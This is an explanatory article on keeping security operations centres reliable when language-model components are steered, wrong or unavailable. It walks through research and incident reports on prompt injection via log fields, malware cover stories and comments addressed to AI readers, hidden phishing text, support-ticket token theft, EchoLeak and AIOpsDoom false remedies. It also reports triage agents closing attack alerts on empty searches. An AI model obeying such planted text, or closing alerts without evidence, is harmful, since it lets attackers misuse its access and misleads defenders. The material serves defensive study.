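# Designing security operations that keep working when an AI component is unreliable

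## What does AI do in security operations, and how can it become unreliable?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The team works from telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their activity. Detection tools search the telemetry and raise an alert when something may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check each one, and the work is repetitive. Many SOCs now give part of this work to large language models, which generate text from the text they receive. The model, together with its prompts, data connections and tools, is an AI component of the SOC.

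An AI component can fail in ways that ordinary security software does not. An outsider can manipulate it with a sentence in an email, and it can report a finding that no log supports. It can also be unavailable when the team needs it most. A SOC that relies on AI therefore needs a way to keep working when the AI fails, and designing that starts with understanding the work the SOC does.

### From detection rule to closed ticket

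An alert begins with a detection rule, a written pattern that software compares with incoming telemetry. Engineers tune many rules for broad coverage, so these rules fire repeatedly on common activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as a benign trigger, in which the rule matches correctly but the activity is legitimate in that environment. According to the paper, analysts in large operations face tens of thousands of alerts a day.

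*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports one such alert from a university SOC where two researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. A rule there looks for the default hostname pattern of Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer inside a network reachable from the internet. A device on campus connects to a matching hostname, the rule fires, and the alert joins the queue as a ticket.

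The next step is triage, in which a first-line ("tier 1") analyst decides whether to close the alert, investigate further or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. A needless escalation takes up an analyst's time, but a wrong closure can let an attack continue unseen because a closed alert may get no further review.

To decide, the analyst gathers evidence. At the university, the analyst checked the outside address against reputation services, then searched the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of security logs) for the internal address that had contacted it. Network lease records tied that address to a device, and a registration portal tied the device to a person. Each query needed the answer to the one before. The analyst spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of the time on judgement. Students at a university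 run their own devices, and it is not unusual for one to set up a tunnel. That fact settled the tunnel alerts, but none of these systems contained it.

If the evidence points to an attack, the SOC locks an account, blocks an address or isolates a computer from the network, usually following a written playbook. The analyst then files a report and closes the ticket.

Language models have reached every one of these steps, though not to the same depth. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and recorded which uses were real and which only imagined:

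- **Detection.** Engineers used models to draft detection rules, with mixed results; one found that the model confused the products the rules were for. About half of the interviewees could imagine a model that reads raw logs and raises alarms itself, but they doubted that it was feasible, because of the data volume and because alarms should not depend on chance. One SOC had built an application to analyse more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filter.
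- **Triage.** Interviewees thought it feasible for a model to compare a new alert with past ones and suggest a verdict. An analyst who had tried model-based triage found the output too generic for customers' particular systems.
- **Investigation.** Models turned plain-language questions into SIEM queries and explained unfamiliar logs. General-purpose models often got the queries wrong, while some interviewees praised the versions that vendors build into their own SIEM products.
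- **Response.** Most uses concerned planning, such as looking for gaps in playbooks. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had gone further and automated parts of the response, including the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.
- **Reporting.** Practitioners rated this use high on both impact and feasibility, and at least one SOC had it in production.

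### Advising and acting

What happens to a model's output matters more than the step at which the model works. When a model advises, a person reads the output and decides what to do. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month field study of the simplest form of this, in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, asked it to explain, analyse or write commands. A wrong answer to such a query does harm only if the analyst believes it.

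An agent uses tools to work toward a goal, choosing each step based on what the last tool returned and continuing until it reaches the goal. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) contrasts this with older SOC automation, whose playbooks mostly follow a fixed sequence and break on unexpected input. Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, it suits the chain of lookups described above, but nobody has written down in advance what it will do.

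Some agents still only advise. The university SOC's agent, the Companion, chose its own queries and drafted a report, but all its tools were read-only and an analyst closed every ticket. A faulty run wasted an investigation but changed nothing in the SOC's systems. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. The analysts had picked which tickets to give it, so these percentages do not measure accuracy, but they do show that analysts used its evidence while still making the decisions themselves.

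Other agents act, meaning their output takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Isolating a computer is one example. Closing an alert also counts, even though it touches no machine, because people may never look at the event again. Vendors now sell components that come close to acting without review. In SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), the security company Huntress describes an agent that investigates, writes incident reports, and passes a case to human analysts when its confidence is low. This is the company's own account, and the arrangement depends on the agent's confidence being low when its answer is wrong.

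### How widely SOCs use these tools

The best recent figures come from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a report from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of its 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of SOC operations. Another 43% use them outside any defined workflow, often as individuals and without a shared way of checking the output. Machine learning includes the statistical anomaly detectors that SOCs ran long before language models, so 79% is best read as an upper limit on language-model use in this sample.

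A separate SANS survey of 536 security and IT practitioners had similar results. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. But SANS Institute (2026) reports that only 27% call their deployment mature production, and that 63% see significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. The rise in reported shortcomings may partly reflect more people using the tools in earnest. SANS does not sell SOC agents, but more than a dozen technology companies sponsored the survey, and some of them sell AI security products.

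Vendors' surveys deserve more caution because vendors sell products in this market. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents have deployed AI and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. It also claims that AI cuts its users' investigation time by about a third on average.

None of these surveys measures how many SOCs let a model close alerts or change systems without human involvement. Thurner and colleagues found that their interviewees clearly preferred assistance to automation, but they recruited people who already had experience with language models, and a rate cannot be estimated from 25 interviews.

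### Why text can steer the model

Whether it advises or acts, a model in a SOC processes material that outsiders wrote, so attackers can control some of the text it receives. They write phishing emails themselves, and they can put text in a web server's log, which records requested addresses, by requesting an address that contains it.

Older software has a dependable way to handle such material. Databases, for example, can be attacked by SQL injection, in which an outsider types a command into a web form and badly written software passes it to the database to execute. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command.

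A language model does not separate its instructions from the material it reads. An application joins the instructions ("summarise this email and say whether it is malicious") and the email into one prompt, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model predicts the most likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats, using the same calculation for the instructions and the email. If the email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, that sentence influences the prediction in the same way as the real instructions, and sometimes the model follows it instead. Steering a model through the material it reads, rather than through its user's request, is called indirect prompt injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says that web pages, documents, emails and tickets can all carry such instructions, and a SOC's model may read all four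 in a morning.

Developers can train a model to prioritize the application's instructions, or mark the untrusted part of the prompt as data. Both make injection harder, but neither creates a boundary, because the marks are just more text and the training only shifts probabilities. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the weakness may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. The possible damage therefore depends on those privileges. An attacker who manipulates a model that can only write summaries can make it produce a false one, but if the model has tools, the attacker can, in the worst case, do anything those tools allow.

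### Steered, wrong or absent

Prompt injection is only one way an AI component can fail in a SOC. There are three kinds of failure, and a team that prepares for one is still exposed to the other two.

**An attacker can steer the model** and choose where it errs. The model may judge nearly every ordinary alert correctly and still fail on the one that matters, because the attacker wrote that alert's text to mislead it. Average accuracy on past cases is therefore a poor measure of this risk. Adding a second model may not help, because if it reads the same email, it also reads the planted sentence. Blocking known phrases also does little, since an attacker can keep rewording them. David C therefore emphasizes safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In a SOC, the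 safeguard might be a policy engine, which is ordinary software that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules.

Even without an attacker, a model can misjudge an alert because it lacks local knowledge, searches badly or produces a fabricated output. A fabricated output is a statement of evidence, fact or completed action that has no basis in the data or in what was done. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspected data theft, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night looked like theft and nobody had given the model the backup schedule.

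Missed attacks are the more dangerous form. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs of triage agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. Each agent had to search a working SIEM for its own evidence. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, even though no one was trying to deceive the agents. Agents repeatedly closed an alert because a search returned no records, although this showed only that the one search had found nothing. When the researchers reorganised the work so that a separate agent challenged each proposed verdict and closing an alert required stronger evidence, the same underlying model missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

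These rates come from one four-day scenario in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts were two types of website scanning, so they will not carry over directly to another SOC. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On 135 alerts, GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and was highly accurate on the real attacks. However, the test supplied a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. Finding the right evidence may be harder for current agents than interpreting it, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

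A team can estimate the rate of such errors by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts or by using known-answer tests, which are planted cases whose correct verdict the team already knows. Where the rate is too high, the team can require more evidence for closing an alert. A policy engine would not have helped with most of the misses above, because the agents had permission to close alerts.

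An AI component can be **absent** because the provider has an outage, the model refuses a request that looks like help with an attack, or the supplier withdraws the product. There is then no output to check or restrict, so the remedy is a fallback mode, a prepared way of working in which the model has less authority or none. This mode needs people who can still do the work by hand, and that ability may fade. The university SOC's Companion was optional and only a few months old when one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." During maintenance periods, three analysts asked when it would be back.

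An unannounced change of model also belongs here, even though the service keeps responding, because the team's old test results no longer describe the model in use. Known-answer tests can reveal the change. The team is then in much the same position as in an outage, since it has to decide how much work to give a model it has not yet measured.

### A day with 1,000 alerts

The trade-offs are easier to see in a hypothetical SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day. Its model closes 940 of them and escalates 60 to analysts. An analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, and the team has 36 analyst-hours a day for this work. The escalations take 20 hours, which leaves 16. In that time, the team could re-examine 48 of the 940 alerts the model closed, or about 5%.

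Twenty minutes is only a plausible figure. Analysts in the university study estimated that a usual ticket takes 8 to 20 minutes to handle by hand and an unfamiliar one up to an hour. Prophet Security's respondents averaged roughly 75 minutes per investigation.

The share of escalated alerts matters just as much. At 20 minutes per alert, the team can review 108 alerts in 36 hours, so it has no slack left once the model escalates 10.8% of the queue. The five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%, and the redesigned system, which missed far fewer attacks, escalated 18.4%. In the invented SOC, 18.4% would mean 184 alerts and about 61 hours of work a day. A real queue would probably produce fewer escalations, because attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test and are much rarer in daily operation. The example includes no count of real attacks among the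 940 closed alerts, and the team would have to check those alerts to get one.

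## How can an email, log entry or malware file make the model misjudge an attack?

The 940 alerts that the model closes in this invented SOC may include attacks it misjudged by accident. An attacker can also try to cause a misjudgment by writing text that changes how the model interprets the evidence. If this works, the model labels the attack as harmless, leaves it out of a summary, or stops the analysis before reaching a verdict. The attacker can benefit even if the model only advises, because an analyst who trusts a wrong label moves on to the next alert.

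### The evidence carries the attacker's text

An attacker doesn't have to wait long for a SOC's model to read a planted instruction, because the SOC's systems record hostile activity on purpose. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page has to wait until the victim's model opens that page. A web server logs the requested address and the user agent, a line of text in which the visitor's software identifies itself. Logs also record the username from a failed login and the domain name from a domain lookup. The attacker chooses all of this text and needs no account or foothold in the network to do so.

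Blocking an attack does not stop the attacker's text from reaching the model. A firewall that stops a request usually logs it, and if the log entry raises an alert, the text goes to the model as part of the alert. Phishing emails and malware files reach the model because somebody wants them analysed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) calls attacks on the model through log text "log-substrate prompt injection" and points out that a single request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to hide it.

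The SOC cannot simply delete potentially misleading text before the model reads it. In an SQL injection attempt, for example, the hostile command is part of the requested address, so deleting the address would also delete evidence of the attack.

### Testing four attacks on three tasks

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well this works on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They generated synthetic logs of common attacks, such as SQL injection and credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. To each malicious log they added one of four types of text, in a field that a real attacker could control:

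- **Direct override:** an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and call the event harmless.
- **Persona hijack:** a false claim that somebody with authority, such as a SOC administrator, has already cleared the event.
- **Context manipulation:** an imitation of the structure around the log, such as a false end-of-log marker followed by a forged verdict.
- **Obfuscated payload:** an instruction made to look like encoded data.

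Depending on the task, the model classified each log, summarised it or recommended a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign, wrote a summary that omitted or played down the malicious activity, or recommended doing nothing.

Pandey and Bhujang ran every attack and task without a defence and then with each of three simple defences. The first marked each field and told the model that the field's content was untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the marking, dropped the filter and restricted the output to fixed choices, such as one of three labels. This gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

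Direct overrides never changed a classification, even without a defence, and obfuscated payloads failed in every condition. False claims of authority were far more effective, causing the undefended classifier to label 68% of the malicious logs benign. Ordinary error cannot explain that figure, because the same model labelled none of the malicious logs benign when they carried a direct override.

Summaries were even easier to corrupt. Without defenses, context manipulation hid 17% of logs from the classifier but corrupted 96% of summaries. According to Pandey and Bhujang, this is because writing a summary involves more choices, including which evidence to mention and how strongly to word it. In their scoring, none of these summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed the problem.

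The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best in each combination, followed by the average that Pandey and Bhujang report for each defence.

| Task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and phrase filter | Marked fields and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommended response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
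| Average over all attacks and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Restricted output has the lowest average attack success rate, 11.8%, but the risk is higher than that because half of the 12 conditions averaged use direct overrides or obfuscated payloads, which succeeded at most 1% of the time under this defence. Without them the average is 23.5%. An attacker who picks the most effective attack type for each task succeeds 33%, 38% or 20% of the time, depending on the task, and trying several types takes only a few more requests.

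Restricted output is not clearly the strongest defence when judged by the most successful attack. Persona hijacks fooled the classifier 15% of the time when the fields were marked, and 33% of the time when the output was also restricted. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having fewer possible answers made the classifier more likely to label doubtful cases benign, but they did not test that explanation. They also did not test the phrase filter and restricted output together, though a careful team would probably use both.

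These rates are per log entry. A real intrusion usually leaves several entries, so defenders may still catch an attacker who hides a third of them.

The study is also hard to apply to a current SOC. It used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* classes the model as lightweight and found that newer models were consistently better at alert triage when no attacker was trying to mislead them. The study's logs came from templates and lacked the truncated fields and vendor quirks of real logs. On the other hand, the injected texts were fixed, whereas a real attacker could revise a text that failed.

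Pandey and Bhujang also showed how quickly such results go out of date. They built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, compared with 0% for the real model.

### Cover stories work where instructions fail

Tests on newer models point the same way. Plain instructions now achieve very little, but a plausible false explanation can still change the verdict.

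*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated large company. The prompt told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. When Canale added fixed instructions to the fields, flash-lite closed one attack because of them and Gemini 4 closed none.

Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for fields an intruder would control, such as a command line or the stated reason for an action. After each attempt, it received only the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without injected text. With injected text, it closed 22% of the others on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 attacks without injected text. With it, the model closed 17% of the others on the first attempt, and further attempts did not raise that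 figure.

The successful texts were cover stories, such as a command made to look like a routine health check or a ticket number given as the reason for an action, and contained no instructions. Telling the model to treat fields as data does not help, because a false explanation can mislead it even when read as data. The model has to give such explanations some weight, since an honest administrator's command line might contain the same words. Someone has to look outside the log to tell a false explanation from a true one, for instance by checking whether the ticket exists.

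The first-attempt figures are probably closer to real conditions, because an outside attacker rarely learns what verdict a SOC's model gave. The figures for eight attempts with feedback would apply to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the same product. The counts are also small, since 17% of the remaining Gemini 4 cases is only four attacks.

Closing one alert did not always hide the attack. Canale also placed Gemini 4 at the end of a fuller detection pipeline and tested the adaptive attacker on seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but both attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

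Cover stories also work in malware. A tool that analyses programs with a language model usually gives the model only the file's readable text, descriptive details such as the product name, and a list of the system functions the program uses. The malware's author controls much of this material. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, took 50 malicious Windows programs and added a block of text that never runs. The text falsely identified each program as a security product and gave a harmless explanation for its suspicious behaviour.

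Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the original programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Override instructions in the same position changed none of the 35 to benign. The suspicious functions were still in the evidence, but the cover story gave an innocent explanation for them, since genuine security products also monitor processes and capture screens.

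The story works better when it fits the evidence. Choi and colleagues compared three simpler versions on the same 35 programs. Presenting the program as an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts to benign, compared with 51% for part of an authorised penetration test and 83% for a security product. The security-product story fitted less well on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled botnet malware for internet-connected devices, and Gemini called 16 of them benign.

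GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a disguised program benign in these tests. However, GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of the 35 Windows programs a verdict below malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 43%. Choi and colleagues counted these as downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, but the other two models may have rated some of the programs only suspicious even without the disguise. Real downgrades would still help an attacker, because analysts tend to handle the most severe cases first.

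Choi and colleagues also warned Gemini that the attacker controls the text inside a program, and told it to verify any claims in that text about the program. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of the 35 programs to 15. The warning could not give the model information it lacked, such as whether the program carries the supposed vendor's digital signature, which software outside the model can check.

### One planted text can look like several findings

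Analysts often trust a finding more when several tools agree on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) showed in *When Binaries Talk Back* that this can mislead them when all the tools draw on the same planted text. A tool that lists readable text will show a planted phrase, and so will a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program. A summary built from their output may then repeat the phrase. Each tool has worked correctly, but their agreement is not evidence that the phrase is true.

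Santos-Grueiro ran three analysis tools on 16 specially built programs and had two models draft reports from the combined output. A rule then accepted a claim if enough suitable records supported it. The rule accepted a false claim in all 32 drafts. For eight of the programs, no draft based on a single tool had enough support for the same claim. When the rule grouped records by origin before counting them, it rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

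Planted text of this kind can mislead an investigation without making malware look harmless. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, it suggests that a program steals passwords when no working part of the program does. Investigators who accept the claim may spend their time on the wrong threat.

### Malware written for an AI reader

Attackers already write text for models to read. Fetterman (2026) traces the practice in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for Cisco's threat research group, Talos. The earliest malware in his account is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script is a harmless number generator. Computers ignore comments when they run a script, so the comment could only mislead a reader.

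Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. By July 2026 it had collected 84 samples in four malware families that try to influence AI analysis. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread shows that attackers expect AI analysis, but it doesn't show that the comment works.

In 2025 the security company Check Point described another early case, a Windows malware prototype that contained a single direct instruction to the model analysing it. When researchers tested the prototype, the model detected the instruction and did not follow it, according to Choi and colleagues.

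SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight is a backdoor for Macs that can steal browser data and saved passwords. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it to North Korea with high confidence. The malware contains 38 false system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes, about an expired login token, a lack of memory or disk space, or security flaws in the analysis itself. The text imitates the formatting that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file's contents, so that a model might mistake the messages for real faults in its session.

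According to SentinelLABS, the messages in Gaslight are meant to make a model abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. The attacker apparently did not need the model to call the program harmless. If nobody in the SOC follows up on a file that has no verdict, an aborted analysis is almost as useful to the attacker as a benign label. Choi and colleagues ranked an "unknown" verdict closer to benign than to suspicious for the same reason.

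SentinelLABS published no measure of whether the messages worked. When its report came out, static scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, did not detect the program. That is little evidence that the messages worked, because they target language models rather than conventional scanners.

SentinelLABS notes that earlier attempts to disrupt AI analysis relied on a single block of text. Leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware family included a special string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. Malicious software packages in the Hades campaign put false system instructions ahead of the harmful code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a prompt in the same broader campaign that instructed any model reading the file to report the package as clean.

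UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used a still simpler trick that ESET calls GuardBreaker. In an attack on a target in Ukraine, the group put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script comment, apparently hoping that the model's safety training would make it refuse and stop before reaching the malicious code. The group is a serious opponent. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), it has handed victims over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

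An attacker can also fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, before the model reaches the harmful part of a file. ESET describes a malicious package for JavaScript developers whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times. The repetition was meant to leave no room for the malicious code that followed.

Fetterman gives one of the few success rates for techniques that attackers have used. In Talos's tests, the best of them steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. He adds that the text used in these attacks must be readable to affect a model, so defenders can always search for it. Searching helps against comments addressed to AI systems, which have little reason to appear in ordinary software. It helps less against the cover stories in *ALIBI*, because they resemble the product information in legitimate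 programs.

### Code scanners

Companies also use language models to scan code that outsiders submit or publish, and attackers have tried to mislead those scanners too. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. Mandiant responded to supply-chain compromises associated with a group called UNC6780, or TeamPCP. The group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. The summary gives no success rate.

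According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) by Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, the company's threat team found a script in March 2026 containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, stating that the code was safe. The team then added similar notices to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models in 18,400 calls.

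A few notices reduced detection more than many did. The most vulnerable model detected 90% of the original scripts, but only 67% after the team scattered 20 notices through each one. With 1,000 notices, most models treated the repetition as suspicious, and one of them flagged 91% of the scripts.

Cloudflare concludes that the share of notices in a file matters more than their number. Average detection was 67.3% for unaltered scripts, 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, and 99% when they made up more than 25%. File size may explain part of this pattern, because the same number of notices takes up a smaller share of a larger file. Regardless of the notices, the models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. The drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence that the notices themselves had an effect, because it compares the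 same model on the same scripts.

The size result matters for a SOC even without prompt injection, because an attacker can hide a few harmful lines in a large, legitimate code library. Part of the file may not fit in the context window, and even if it all fits, the model may miss the harmful lines among so much harmless code.

### Phishing pages and emails

A phishing attacker who writes text to mislead a detection model must keep the victim from noticing it. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied how this works on phishing websites. A detection model may read the page's source code, its web address and a screenshot, while a visitor sees only the displayed page and often ignores the address. An attacker can therefore hide text in the source code's comments, in invisible page elements, or in tiny print that almost matches the background. The attacker can also put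 text in images or the web address.

Koide and colleagues group the attacks by their intended effect. Some present the page as a training exercise or research project, another form of cover story. Others give the model a new role with weaker standards, provoke a refusal, or demand so much output that the analysis slows down or fails. An attacker can also ask for the answer in a different format, so that the software receiving it cannot read the verdict even if the model correctly recognises the phishing page.

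Even state-of-the-art models remained vulnerable in controlled experiments and on real phishing sites. Stronger prompts, a list of brands' legitimate domains and checks on the output format made attacks succeed less often, but did not make the models immune.

Most emails are built from the same kind of code as web pages, so they can also contain invisible text, and a phishing email usually includes a link whose wording the attacker controls. An AI email filter that reads the source of a message therefore has much the same problem as a website detector. The success rates may differ, because Koide and colleagues tested websites rather than emails. An email filter can also use evidence that a web page lacks, such as the sender's history and whether the sending server was authorised to use the sender's domain.

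## How can a ticket or alert make an AI agent act for an attacker?

When an email filter misjudges a phishing message, the attacker still has to get the recipient to act on it. The attacker may not need a person to act if planted text reaches an agent that can query a customer database, change network settings or run commands. The attacker can then try to choose the agent's next action as well as its verdict on the ticket or alert.

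### Borrowed authority

An outsider who submits a ticket usually has no access to the systems behind it, but the agent that reads the ticket does, because it needs credentials to do its work. If the ticket's text gets the agent to run a query, the database accepts the agent's valid credentials and returns the data. The attacker has used the agent's access without stealing a password or breaking into a machine, and nothing in the query shows that an outsider suggested it.

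A ticket or alert can make an AI agent act for an attacker when the agent reads text that an outsider can write and can also do something that the outsider cannot. David C had this danger in mind when he called the model a confusable deputy. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, says in its *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) that once an agent can both read a security log and change production systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line". His examples include firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, phishing mailboxes, support tickets and vendors' bulletins, all of which a SOC's agent might read.

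A test by Mandiant shows how an attacker can combine an agent's legitimate permissions to steal code. According to Help Net Security, the testers targeted an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the pipelines that build and release its software. They got it to cooperate by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting service. GitHub was an approved destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code and upload it to the testers' account. The testers seem to have addressed the assistant directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection.

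### One ticket from submission to theft

Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes a support-ticket attack in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. A company connects an agent to its database to triage tickets, and the agent posts the database's authentication tokens in a public comment thread. Anyone who holds these tokens can use an account without its password. The attack requires six permissions, but the attacker doesn't have to steal any of them.

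| Step | What happens | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker submits a ticket with instructions in its text | Any customer's right to open a ticket |
| 2 | The support application stores the ticket | The application's right to write to the database |
| 3 | The agent reads the ticket during triage | The agent's right to read tickets |
| 4 | The agent follows the instructions and looks up the tokens | The agent's right to read other tables |
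| 5 | The agent posts the tokens as a comment | The agent's right to reply to customers |
| 6 | The attacker reads the comment | Any customer's right to read the public thread |

A web firewall has little to detect in step 1 because the ticket is ordinary prose with no malicious code. Running the agent in an isolated container doesn't help either, since the agent never leaves the systems it is supposed to use. Database permissions can stop step 4, but only if they are narrow enough. Park points out that they typically control which tables an agent can read, not which rows. An agent that needs one customer's record may therefore be able to read everyone's.

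Even a restriction that looks safe may fail. Park describes a connector that was supposed to give agents read-only access to a database but had a flaw, publicly known for more than a year, that let certain queries bypass the restriction. A person was unlikely to write such a query by accident, but an agent might write whatever query a ticket described. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times before Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026, and it disappeared from the download site shortly afterwards. In another demonstration, text in a ticket caused an agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption functions, much as ransomware would, but without any malware.

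Park says the token scenario "is not hypothetical", but names no company that lost data this way. The download count shows how widely the connector spread, but not how many of those users connected it to an agent that read outsiders' tickets.

The attacker can also try more than once, so even a high refusal rate can still leave them with good odds. If an agent refuses a planted request nine times out of ten and the attacker submits ten tickets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, and ten strange tickets might draw attention.

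Email can carry the same kind of attack. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions. If the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal documents and put confidential data into a web address. The worker's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack relied on the worker's own permission to read the files, and the worker did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said that no customers had been affected.

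### A false fault with a false remedy

These attacks rely on the agent obeying an instruction unrelated to its task. A better-disguised attack gives the agent what it is looking for. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents for IT operations. When an alert fires, such an agent searches the running software's telemetry for the cause, gives a diagnosis, and proposes or carries out a repair.

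The attack, called AIOpsDoom, starts from outside and requires no knowledge of the agent. Automated software explores the target's public website and sends it many faulty requests, such as requests for pages or users that do not exist. Applications usually log such errors together with the text that caused them, so the attacker's text ends up in the telemetry. The errors also trigger the alert that starts the agent. In the tests, more than 100 errors within a minute were enough.

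The planted text contains a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a remedy that fits the explanation but would weaken the system. In one example, the attacker attributes the errors to a web server that doesn't support the current encryption standard, and recommends upgrading the server from a software source that the attacker controls. An agent that accepts the explanation still appears to be doing its job, since it was asked to find a cause and a fix.

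Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent apply one of three remedies: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

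The agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of runs. A run counted as a success when the remedy the agent proposed or executed matched the one the attacker wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how often the attacker took over a machine. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the remedies matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

The attack's success rate varied most by application. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the booking system. On the booking system, the attacker's text could enter the telemetry only through web addresses, where encoding replaced spaces and punctuation and made the text hard to read. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). GPT-4.1 sometimes identified repair advice as out of place in a log entry about a missing user.

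The attack also worked without an alert. In a further test, agents checked the applications on a schedule and were not told that anything was wrong. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had been hardest to mislead.

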